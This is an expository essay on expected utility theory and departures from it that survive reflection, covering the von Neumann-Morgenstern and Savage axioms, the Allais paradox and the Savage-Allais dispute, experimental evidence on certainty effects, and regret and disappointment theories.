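# Departures from expected utility that survive reflection: Allais, Ellsberg and fairness preferences

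## Expected utility and the claim that reflection leads to it

Expected utility theory is an account of how a rational agent chooses when the results of a choice are uncertain. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which reflects how strongly she prefers it to the others. She ranks her options by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738, but economists took it up in earnest only after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed, in the 1940s, that it follows from a short list of conditions on preference. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended their result to cases where the probabilities are not given. It remains the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

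Many people do not choose this way. Some pay extra for certainty in a pattern that no set of utilities can reproduce. Some avoid bets whose odds they do not know, and some would rather toss a coin to decide which of two people gets a prize than hand it to one of them. When a theorist explains which condition they have broken, some still make the same choice. Economists and philosophers have argued since the early 1950s about whether these people are making a mistake.

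### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery, in this literature, is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A sure thing counts as a lottery too, with all the probability on one outcome. If a lottery L yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u(x) is the utility of x. An expected-utility maximizer prefers L to another lottery M exactly when EU(L) is greater than EU(M).

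A worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it whatever the weather, which has utility 5. If she leaves it, she either gets wet (utility 0) or walks dry with her hands free (utility 10). Taking it has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has expected utility 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it has 4, so she should leave it. The recommendation therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes.

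Theorists measure those gaps with lotteries. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes none of her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, where this example appears, notes that the procedure works only if she already values lotteries by their expected utility, and that nothing so far has given her a reason to do so.

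Maximizing expected utility is different from maximizing expected money, so a cautious person need not violate the theory. Bernoulli's example was a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, on sale for 9,000. He thought that a rich man would be sensible to buy it and a pauper would not. Both judgments follow if, for example, the utility of money is the square root of one's total wealth (any curve that flattens as wealth grows would do). A man whose entire fortune is 9,000 ducats has utility 94.9 if he keeps it and expected utility 0.5 × 141.4 = 70.7 if he buys, so he refuses. A man with a million ducats has utility 1,000 if he refuses and expected utility of about 1,000.5 if he buys, so he buys.

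Economists call such a flattening curve concave, and the theory uses it to represent ordinary risk aversion. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Savage drew a curve with both concave and convex stretches, so that the same expected-utility maximizer could buy insurance and also gamble. But all of her caution must still come from how good or bad each outcome is, considered separately. She cannot also care about how the possible outcomes are spread across the lottery, as people who depart from the theory often seem to.

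### The axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries and asked what conditions those preferences must meet for the formula to fit them. Four are sufficient. The notation q ≽ r means that the agent finds q at least as good as r.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For every q and r, either q ≽ r or r ≽ q, or both, in which case she is indifferent.
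- Transitivity: her rankings do not run in circles. If q ≽ r and r ≽ s, then q ≽ s.
- Continuity: no lottery is so good or so bad that no odds can offset it. If q ≽ r and r ≽ s, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between r and a lottery that yields q with probability p and s otherwise.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. For every q, r and s and every p above zero, q ≽ r exactly when the mixture "q with probability p, otherwise s" ≽ the mixture "r with probability p, otherwise s".

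None of the four axioms is beyond dispute. Many philosophers think a rational person need not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. They ask only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without contradicting herself. But independence has been criticised the most, and it also contributes the most to the theory, since it is what allows a ranking of lotteries to be expressed as a probability-weighted average of utilities.

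Starmer (2004), in *Friedman’s Risky Methodology*, reconstructs the classic defence of independence, which the economist Paul Samuelson gave in 1952. Suppose a coin toss determines your prize. One option gives you q on heads and s on tails, and the other gives you r on heads and s on tails. Since you get s on tails whichever option you choose, only the heads prize gives you a reason to favour one, so you should choose between the options exactly as you would choose between q and r. The argument's one premise is that outcomes which exclude each other cannot affect each other's value. Butter makes bread better because you eat them together, but you never receive the heads prize and the tails prize together. Someone who wants to defend a departure from independence has to either reject that premise or show that the prizes, properly described, were not the same.

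Savage's version of the condition does without stated probabilities. In his framework there are states of the world, one of which is the true one, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. His sure-thing principle holds that events in which two acts give the same result should not affect the choice between them. He illustrated it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and therefore buys without knowing. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that this is a poor illustration. The businessman compares two acts, and his reasoning is really dominance (an act that is better in every state is better overall), while the principle links two separate choices among four acts. Their own example is a race between three horses:

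| Bet | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Horse 3 makes no difference between f and g, because both pay nothing if it wins, or between f′ and g′, because both pay $100. Without the horse 3 column, the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers f to g must prefer f′ to g′. More exactly, suppose f and g agree outside some event E, and so do f′ and g′, while inside E f′ matches f and g′ matches g. Then if g is at least as good as f, g′ is at least as good as f′. Where the probabilities are known, Pawitan and Lee treat this condition as equivalent to independence.

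### What the representation theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks lotteries exactly as she does. This function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Savage's theorem uses seven postulates to derive a utility function and a single probability for every event from preferences alone. Both results are representation theorems.

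These theorems are conditional on their axioms, so someone who rejects independence can accept every step of the proof without gaining a reason to change her mind. Defending only some of the axioms doesn't establish the conclusion. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended transitivity and independence in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a reader replied that the theorem needs all four conditions.

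The theorems also don't show that an agent whose preferences fit a utility function has one in any deeper sense, still less that she calculates with it. Several philosophers have pointed out that the same preferences also fit other descriptions, in which her degrees of belief break the laws of probability and she does not maximize expected utility. Savage's theorem also requires preferences over acts that could hardly exist, such as one that brings total bliss to everyone in every state of the world, including those where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

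One defence of the formula does not rely on the axioms. By the laws of large numbers, if you take the same gamble many times, your average utility per round will very probably be close to the gamble's expected utility. This is a good argument for a casino, but a much weaker one for someone choosing a career or facing a single offer of a million dollars, because they will not face enough similar choices for the average to settle.

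### Three versions of the convergence claim

The convergence claim is that agents come to maximize expected utility as they become more intelligent or reflect more. People assert it in at least three senses, and evidence or arguments for one may not support another at all.

The descriptive version of the claim is a prediction that people will move toward expected utility if they are given time and shown the axioms and where their choices violate them. Experiments can test this directly.

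According to the ideal version, perfectly clear reflection would require conformity regardless of how people behave in experiments, so this version has to be supported by argument. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, offers one of the most ambitious arguments, starting from an example of Savage's. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and realizes that he was about to make an error. Hammond generalizes from this kind of regret, which is over a foreseeable mistake rather than bad luck. He asks which preferences could guide someone through every finite tree of successive decisions and chance events without such regret, and proves that they must be complete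 and transitive and satisfy independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. The result is impressive, but it relies on the strong assumption that one fixed set of preferences over consequences must account for behaviour in every tree and in every later part of every tree. A critic can hold that the risks she has already run still bear on what she should do next.

On the pressure version, agents who violate the axioms lose out, so learning or competition will eliminate the violations, possibly without any reflection. The LessWrong post *Why you must maximize expected utility* gives the strongest form of this claim, that anyone with a consistent direction in which they want to steer the future must be an expected-utility maximizer. The usual mechanism is the money pump. An agent who prefers q to r, r to s, and s to q will pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with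 the option she started with, but poorer. It is doubtful how far this extends beyond circular preferences. Starmer cites a 2001 result by Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden that preferences can satisfy few if any of the standard conditions and still be immune to money pumps. Much of the argument about advanced AI depends on the pressure version, because some theorists infer from it that any sufficiently capable system will end up behaving like an expected-utility maximizer.

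People can also conform to the axioms under pressure while still thinking them wrong. A trader who drops a preference because it keeps losing her money has learned something about her market, but she may not have changed her mind about the independence axiom.

### When a departure counts as endorsed

The descriptive and ideal versions both need a way to tell a considered preference from a mistake. Gilboa's *Questions in Decision Theory* (2010) proposes that a way of behaving is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after being shown an analysis of it. The analysis cannot include new facts, so regretting a bet because she lost it does not count against her. Regret counts only if a theoretical argument alone produces it, as when she is embarrassed to learn that her preferences are circular.

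Framing effects illustrate this test. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were to save 200 for certain or to take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent took the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, 400 for certain or a one-in-three chance of none, and only 22 percent took the certain option. Hardly anyone defends this pattern, and Gilboa reports that most people who make errors of this type can be brought to see them as errors. He concludes that theorists should teach a principle if people regret breaking it once they understand it. If people hear the explanation and remain unmoved, he thinks theorists should revise the theory, because it has failed as advice as well as description.

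Gilboa acknowledges that the test has odd consequences. Rationality becomes relative to the person, and nobody can establish it from choices alone, so the test is hard to apply to organizations, animals or computer programs. He also imagines two people who both violate independence. A theorist explains the axiom to them. One understands it and wants to change her answers, while the other doesn't understand it and keeps his. Under the test, her original choices were irrational and his were rational.

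A reflectively endorsed departure is a violation of an expected-utility axiom that the agent stands by after understanding the axiom, the violation and the arguments on both sides. Someone who does not follow the arguments does not meet this standard. Meeting it rules out the easiest explanation, that the agent had not noticed the violation, but does not prove that the departure is correct, since people can understand an argument and still wrongly resist it. Gilboa and co-authors distinguish choices that any reasonable person could be convinced are right from choices that the chooser cannot be convinced are wrong. A reflectively endorsed departure has a claim to the second, weaker status. Defenders and critics of expected utility disagree about whether the theory has a claim to the first.

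Evidence about whether people endorse an axiom is harder to get than evidence about whether their choices obey it. In 1952 Friedman and Savage argued that because the axioms are so appealing, and nobody would deliberately break them, people probably do obey them. Starmer (2005), in *Normative notions in descriptive dialogues*, calls this argument "questionable and, at best, incomplete". He objects that it needs a further premise, that people rarely act against principles they accept, and that this premise is itself an empirical claim with a poor record. If people can accept an axiom without obeying it, then disobeying it does not show that they reject it, and a count of how many people violate independence at first sight is very weak evidence on whether independence is a good rule. Choices are evidence on that question only when they are linked to the chooser's judgement, as when she has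 seen the axiom, seen her own violation, and chosen again. Savage is the most famous case. He broke his own principle when he first met a pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais, then went back over them and decided that the principle was sound and that he had chosen badly.

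## The Allais choices and the dispute between Allais and Savage

Savage himself violated expected utility on a pair of choices that has become the best-known objection to the theory. Allais, a French economist, devised the pair in 1952 and published it in 1953, with prizes in francs. In the usual dollar version, you choose between A and B, and then separately between C and D.

| Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
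|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose A and D. They choose A because they would rather have a million dollars for certain than run a small risk of getting nothing. C and D will both probably pay nothing, and the chances of winning are nearly the same, so people choose D for its larger prize. Each choice seems sensible, but no expected-utility maximizer can make both.

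### Why no utilities fit

An expected-utility maximizer prefers A to B only if

u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

Taking 0.89u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

She prefers D to C only if

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0),

and taking 0.89u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m),

which is the reverse of the previous condition. If we set u($0) at 0 and u($5m) at 1, then choosing A requires the utility of a million dollars to be above 10/11, and choosing D requires it to be below 10/11. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't help. Someone for whom the first million is worth nearly as much as five will choose A, but she should then choose C as well. A special horror of ending up with nothing doesn't help either, as long as it enters only through u($0), because the contradiction holds whatever number we put there.

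The algebra shows that the choices violate expected utility, but not which axiom is responsible. To connect the choices to independence, let L be a lottery that gives $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. B is then an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of $1 million, while D is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of nothing. A and C have the same form, with $1 million in place of L. By independence, both choices should therefore depend only on whether you prefer $1 million or L.

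This argument relies on the assumption that a lottery over lotteries is equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, points out that the choices could equally well count against that assumption. Most theorists have blamed independence instead, and he suspects that the most influential reason is pragmatic, since alternative theories are mathematically easier to build if the assumption about compound lotteries is kept.

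The related common-ratio problem reduces the chances of winning in both options by the same factor. Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, illustrate it with a choice between $100 million for certain and a 98% chance of $500 million, followed by a choice between a 1% chance of $100 million and a 0.98% chance of $500 million. Allais expected many people to take the certain $100 million in the first choice and the chance of $500 million in the second. But each option in the second choice amounts to a 1% chance of playing the corresponding option in the first. If u($100m) is greater than 0.98u($500m) + 0.02u($0), then multiplying both sides by 0.01 and adding 0.99u($0) to each preserves the inequality, so an expected-utility maximizer who takes the certain prize must also take the 1% chance of $100 million.

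The pattern doesn't require any option to be certain. At the Paris conference where Allais and Savage met, a French engineer named Morlat proposed a grimmer example with prizes in francs:

| Option | Guillotine | 1,000 F | 2,000 F | 1,000,000 F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| First choice, riskier | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| Second choice, safer | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
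| Second choice, riskier | 50% | – | – | 50% |

Morlat reported that many people he thought reasonable took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, where the risks of death seemed about equal. In each choice, the riskier option adds one percentage point to the chance of death in exchange for the same improvement in the prizes, so expected utility requires the same preference in both.

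### Savage changes his mind

Savage was at the conference in May 1952 to present the axioms of the book he was writing, *The Foundations of Statistics*. During a lunch break Allais asked him to make the two choices, and he picked A and D. Savage described the episode in the book, published in 1954, and explained why he had changed one of his answers. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) reconstruct his reasoning in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

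He imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with the prizes allocated as follows. (His own amounts were $500,000 and $2.5 million.)

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Savage reasoned that if the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, his choice makes no difference in either problem. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, for which both problems offer the same choice between an outright gift of the smaller prize and a 10-to-1 chance of the larger one. He preferred the gift, so he chose A over B and, contrary to his first reaction, C over D. He concluded, "I have corrected an error", although he admitted that he still felt drawn to his original answers.

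Savage kept A because of his "purely personal taste" for the gift. Someone who preferred the 10-to-1 chance could follow the same reasoning and choose B and D, so the table alone didn't determine which answer Savage would change.

### What the table assumes

The table shows which principle the Allais choices violate, which the algebra could not do. A and B give the same result on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D. On tickets 1 to 11, A matches C and B matches D. The sure-thing principle covers this situation, so anyone who chooses A and D must reject either the principle or one of those choices.

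But the table gives her no reason to keep the principle. She can agree that once someone has drawn ticket 57, it no longer matters what she chose. But she chooses before the draw, and she may think that tickets 12 to 100 matter a great deal then, because they complete a guarantee in A but not in C. Savage's inference from "it will not matter if one of these tickets comes up" to "I can ignore these tickets" applies the sure-thing principle. His reasoning therefore shows what someone who accepts the principle should do about the Allais choices, but it isn't independent evidence for the principle.

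Savage also assumed that it doesn't matter how the prizes line up across the tickets. Allais's problem specified only probabilities, and the economist Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that other tables fit them equally well. If D pays its $5 million on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11, its probabilities stay the same, but C and D no longer share a blank on those ten tickets. Crossing out the tickets on which the options agree then no longer reduces the two choices to the same problem. Mongin accepts this objection and calls Savage's reasoning specious. Dietrich and colleagues also think the table can represent Allais's options only because Savage assumes that the alignment of prizes is irrelevant.

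Hagen's objection is awkward, however, for most people who make the Allais choices. If you care only about the probabilities of the prizes, you are indifferent between the two versions of D, and Savage needs only one table that suits his argument. To resist him on Hagen's grounds, you have to care about what you would have won on the same ticket with the other option, as people who anticipate regret may. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposes moving the dispute this way, from independence to transitivity and the principle that only the probabilities of outcomes matter. Allais's own arguments are about the spread of outcomes within an option, which is the same in both versions of D, so he needed to reject the sure-thing principle itself.

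Dietrich and colleagues are more interested in what kind of mental process Savage went through, and whether it deserves the name of correcting an error. They divide it into four stages:

1. Savage brings with him his original preferences for A over B and D over C, which he formed when he saw the options as lists of probabilities.
2. Looking at the table, he finds that he prefers C to D on the assumption that the ticket is between 1 and 11, and is indifferent on the assumption that it is between 12 and 100.
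3. He combines these attitudes and concludes that he prefers C to D.
4. He now has two contradictory preferences, and the older one disappears.

Only the third stage is reasoning in the full sense. Their account draws on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that believing rationality requires something does not let you reason your way into it, and that reasoning can create attitudes but not remove them. Savage avoids the first difficulty because he never argues from a premise about what rationality requires. He follows a rule that seems right to him as he applies it. The old preference then fades without an argument. Savage described something similar happening when he noticed that three of his preferences ran in a circle. He looked at them side by side and found that he no longer held at least one of them.

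It is hard to identify the mistake that Savage corrected. He had not misread the options, miscalculated or given in to temptation. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the two presentations drew his attention to different comparisons. The list of probabilities makes it natural to compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, which seems a trivial difference. The table makes it natural to compare a 1% chance of nothing with no chance at all, which seems a large one. Savage's example of the man who nearly buys a car radio has the same structure, since $93.85 seems small when added to the price of a car and large by itself. He did not explain in either case why one comparison is correct and the other mistaken. They think he trusted the table because it displays acts, states and consequences, the elements of his theory.

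They conclude that Savage's reasoning is coherent and shows how someone can come to satisfy the axiom by reflection. It doesn't show that other people who make the Allais choices are wrong by their own standards. Someone could follow him as far as the third stage and then find that the preference for C over D is the one that disappears, or that her preference for D returns as soon as she looks at the percentages again. This seems right by Savage's own account too, since he wrote that a person in this position has to decide by reflection and that deduction would rarely help. Experimenters have since shown his argument to other people to test whether it persuades them.

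### Allais's defence

Allais was trying to show that a rational person could depart from expected utility, though economists now usually present the Allais choices as evidence that people don't behave as the theory predicts. Mongin shows from the proceedings of the 1952 conference that the theory's failure as a description was hardly in dispute there. Samuelson, who defended the theory more aggressively than anyone else at the conference, called it "rather insignificant" as an explanation of how real people behave. Milton Friedman was the only main participant who made a sustained case for it as a description.

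Allais began with a deliberately short list of what rationality requires. A rational person's preferences form an ordering, she uses objective probabilities where they exist, and she respects first-order stochastic dominance, so she never chooses a lottery over one that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some level. These conditions do not imply expected utility. His opponents could reply that he had left out the requirement they cared about, and Mongin conjectures that this is why Allais also needed the example. If people whom everyone regards as rational choose A and D after careful thought, it is harder to insist that rationality forbids those choices.

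One of the two reasons Allais gave for choosing this way was security. A very prudent person may put great weight on a guaranteed large sum, but may reasonably be bolder and look at the average payoff when no guarantee is available, as with C and D. Late in life Allais still held that independence conflicted with "the preference for security in the neighborhood of certainty", a preference he thought every subject showed.

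Allais's other reason was more general. He thought that the chances within a lottery can complement one another, so that the value of an 11% chance of a million depends on whether the other 89% also gives a million, as in A, or gives nothing, as in C. This denies the premise behind Samuelson's defence of independence, that mutually exclusive outcomes cannot affect each other's value. Allais told Samuelson that Samuelson's argument took the point of view of someone for whom part of the uncertainty had already been resolved, and so left out how the chances combine, which was the point in dispute. This reason also covers Morlat's guillotine example, where an appeal to certainty would not help because no option is safe.

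I think these reasons make the choices intelligible but don't show that they are right. Mongin compares the reasons to the shape of a utility curve, because consistency doesn't determine how much you should value a guarantee, just as it doesn't determine how cautious you should be about money. So the reasons support the claim that a rational person may choose A and D, which was enough to answer Samuelson and Savage. Allais sometimes wanted to make the stronger claim that some people would be irrational to obey the theory.

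Mongin finds support for that stronger claim in what Allais meant by a "rational man". Economists usually call a set of choices rational if they are consistent, but on Mongin's reading, Allais applied the word to the person. A rational man considers everything he thinks relevant, makes his particular choices by general rules of conduct, and is prepared to justify those rules, so that an opponent's arguments don't later change his mind. If his rules allow only A and D, it would be irrational for him to choose otherwise. Mongin admits that he is reading between the lines of the 1953 article.

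The standard is close to that of a reflectively endorsed departure, and neither can settle the dispute between Allais and Savage. Savage also had a general rule, thought hard about a case that seemed to refute it, and stood by his conclusion, so both men were rational by this standard. Allais also had no good way of identifying rational men. He sent his questions mainly to decision theorists and his own students, and Mongin thinks critics had some reason to mock him for equating rationality with reputation and passing exams.

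### How common the pattern is

Allais collected answers in 1952 but did not publish the figures until 1979, when he reported that 46 percent of his small, hand-picked sample had violated expected utility on this problem. Mongin reports violation rates of 27 to 61 percent across five experimental studies from 1968 to 1979, with most between 27 and 42 percent. The highest rate came from Kahneman and Tversky, who chose their numbers carefully. They offered either a certain 2,400 shekels or a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most violators in these studies chose the equivalents of A and D, and few chose B and C.

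Later reviews have made the pattern look much less dependable. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called it "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present each option as a simple list of probabilities instead of a lottery over lotteries. In some designs it is likely to reverse. The effect of presentation is the most troubling result for anyone who thinks the choices express a settled attitude to risk, since such an attitude should not depend on whether the same chances come in one stage or two.

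Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) re-examined 143 designs and 14,909 observations in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* and found that common-ratio choices also vary with the design. Part of the problem is that researchers have kept asking similar questions. Jain and Nielsen note that about a third of the papers in that review used the same parameters as Kahneman and Tversky. Experimenters have also usually set the certain amount high enough that most people will take it, which leaves little chance of seeing anyone switch in the other direction.

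Jain and Nielsen designed their experiment to remove that bias. They offered students a choice between $20 for certain and a lottery over $10, $20 and $30, drawn from 45 lotteries spread evenly over the possible combinations of probabilities. They then mixed both options with a sure $10, so that the student had a 75, 50 or 25 percent chance of getting the option she chose and otherwise received $10. Independence requires the same choice every time. When students had chosen the certain $20, they reversed 15 percent of their choices after mixing, in the direction the certainty effect predicts. When they had chosen the lottery, they reversed 39 percent, a pattern Jain and Nielsen call the reverse certainty effect. This pattern accounted for two-thirds of all violations, and 81 percent of the students showed it more often than the usual effect.

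Random error doesn't seem to explain the difference, which remained after Jain and Nielsen allowed for how evenly each question divided the students. It also remained when they replaced the certain $20 with a lottery that was close to certain. The result counts against Allais's belief that everyone seeks security near certainty, but it doesn't support expected utility, because the reverse pattern also violates independence. People who show the reverse pattern need a different defence from Allais's, because they turned down the guarantee.

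Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) also doubt that certainty itself attracts people. They describe the evidence for the certainty effect in their experiments as "weak to nonexistent" and argue that people are averse to receiving nothing. On this account, A appeals because it removes the risk of receiving nothing, which C and D both carry. Aversion to receiving nothing can't fully explain Jain and Nielsen's results, because the lowest prize in their main experiment was $10, and a version with a lowest prize of $0 gave similar results.

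Their students earned about $20 each, however, and each was paid for only one of 68 questions, so even the "certain" $20 was not quite certain. A person might gamble with $20 but insist on security when the prize would change her life, which is the case Allais had in mind. Experimenters can't afford to offer a real choice between A and B, so at those stakes they have only people's reports of what they would choose.

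## Regret and disappointment as part of the outcome

Someone who chooses A often explains the choice by imagining the one ticket in a hundred on which B pays nothing. Winning nothing would be bad, and knowing she had turned down a certain million would make it much worse. She has no such worry about D, since C would probably have paid nothing either. If that regret counts as part of the outcome, the Allais table describes the outcomes incompletely, and she may not have violated expected utility.

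Regret comes from comparing what you got with what the option you rejected would have paid, and disappointment from comparing it with what else your own option might have paid. If your horse loses, you may regret not backing the winner, but you can be disappointed without thinking about any other bet.

### Putting the feelings into the formula

David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published versions of regret theory in 1982. Suppose lottery L pays xₛ in state s, lottery M pays yₛ, and v is the utility of a payoff considered by itself. The value of choosing L and rejecting M is the sum, over all the states, of

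pₛ × [v(xₛ) + R(v(xₛ) − v(yₛ))]

R is negative when the rejected lottery would have done better (regret), and zero or positive when it would have done worse (rejoicing). The chooser values M in the same way, with L rejected, and takes the lottery with the higher value. If R is always zero, she maximizes expected utility.

To see how this produces the Allais choices, suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 8 and $5 million a utility of 10. Suppose she gets no extra pleasure from having chosen well, but regret lowers her utility by the square of the shortfall, so ending up with 8 when she could have had 10 lowers it by 4. Suppose also that a separate draw settles each lottery.

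| Option | Expected utility without regret | Expected cost of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejecting B) | 8.00 | 0.40 | 7.60 |
| B (rejecting A) | 8.12 | 0.64 | 7.48 |
| C (rejecting D) | 0.88 | 8.94 | −8.06 |
| D (rejecting C) | 1.00 | 6.34 | −5.34 |

Without regret she would choose B and D, which expected utility allows, but with regret she chooses A and D. B's regret penalty of 0.64 comes from a 1% chance of falling short by 8. C's penalty is large because there is an 8.9% chance that D pays $5 million while C pays nothing.

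In *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023) worked out the conditions a regret function must meet to give this result. The step from nothing to $1 million must matter more to the person choosing than the step from $1 million to $5 million, and one large difference must weigh more than the same difference split in two. The pattern also depends on wealth. With one setting of their functions, a person who starts with more than about $21,000 chooses B and D.

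The separate draws are essential. In Savage's table, where the same 100 tickets settle both lotteries, C and D both pay nothing on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets cause no regret. The value of C becomes 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48 and the value of D becomes 1.00 − 0.64 = 0.36, so she now chooses C. She agrees with Savage about his table but denies, as Hagen did, that it represents the choice Allais offered her.

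Unlike regret, disappointment depends only on the chosen lottery. Bell, and Loomes and Sugden, modeled it in the mid-1980s by comparing each payoff with that lottery's expected utility. If disappointment lowers utility by 0.3 times the square of the shortfall, A is worth 8 and B is worth 7.92, while C is worth 0.67 and D is worth 0.73. These values stay the same however the prizes line up across the tickets, so Savage's table would not change her mind. The Allais choices alone cannot show whether regret or disappointment is responsible. In *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, Loomes and Sugden (1987) complained that researchers had designed most experiments with conventional theory in mind, and ran one to separate the two feelings.

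### Cycles and dominated choices

Regret theory has a serious drawback, which is that the value of a lottery depends on what else is on offer. Suppose that one of three equally likely tickets decides the payoff, that utility equals dollars, and that regret again subtracts the square of the shortfall.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Y | $20 | $30 | $10 |
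| Z | $30 | $10 | $20 |

All three options offer the same chances of the same prizes. But if she chooses X over Y, she falls short by $10 on two tickets, for an average regret of 67. If she chooses Y over X, she falls short by $20 on one ticket, for an average regret of 133. So she prefers X to Y. For the same reason, she prefers Y to Z and Z to X, which exposes her to a money pump.

If each of Y's prizes rises by a dollar, to $21, $31 and $11, Y first-order stochastically dominates X, but she still chooses X because its average regret is 81, against 120 for Y. A defender of regret theory can reply that X pays more on ticket 3, and that no one following the theory would choose an option that pays less on every ticket. This reply works only if it matters how the prizes line up across tickets, which is the theory's central idea.

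Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1992) tested both predictions. They found clear evidence that people violate dominance in the way regret theory predicts, but also that choices between options with identical chances, like X and Y, were entirely consistent with expected utility. Yet anyone whose regret leads her to choose X over the improved Y should prefer X to the original Y even more strongly. So something other than regret may have caused at least some of the dominated choices.

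The evidence on cycles is also divided. Starmer, Loomes and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, designed an experiment to remove three other explanations for apparent cycles, such as differences between choosing a lottery and pricing it, and still found systematic cycles of the kind regret theory predicts. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014) used a more demanding method, measuring regret models and using the measurements to build tests for each subject. They found very few cycles, although their subjects did depart from expected utility. Regret may therefore explain some choices without being the main reason people depart from expected utility.

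Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that the cycles disappear if separate draws settle the lotteries and the regret function is exponential. Each lottery then has a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives, and the person chooses the lottery with the higher score, so preferences are transitive. The cycles can return if the same draw settles the lotteries.

### Redescription

Unlike regret theory, which changes the formula, redescription keeps the formula and changes the list of outcomes. B's worst result becomes "nothing, after passing up a sure million", which differs from the "nothing" that C and D offer. Choosing A and D then satisfies independence, because B and D no longer contain the same bad outcome and the algebra that linked the two choices no longer applies.

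How bad the new outcome has to be depends on her other utilities. If $1 million has a utility of 8 on the scale from 0 to 10, she can rationally choose A only if "nothing, after passing up a sure million" has a utility below −12. Missing the million would have to lower her utility by more than the difference between nothing and $5 million. If $1 million has a utility of 9, the new outcome only has to have a utility below −1. So if there is some independent way to measure the utilities, redescription is plausible for some people who choose A and D and strained for others.

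However, theorists can redescribe outcomes in this way to fit any preference. They can label every outcome with the option that produced it, so that no outcome occurs under two options. They can also give each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers, and use that number as the utility of every outcome the option can produce. Each option's expected utility is then its number, whatever the probabilities are, so the person maximizes expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, calls this the problem of proliferation. We can no longer infer the person's probabilities or next choice from their preferences, and the theory rules out only cyclic preferences.

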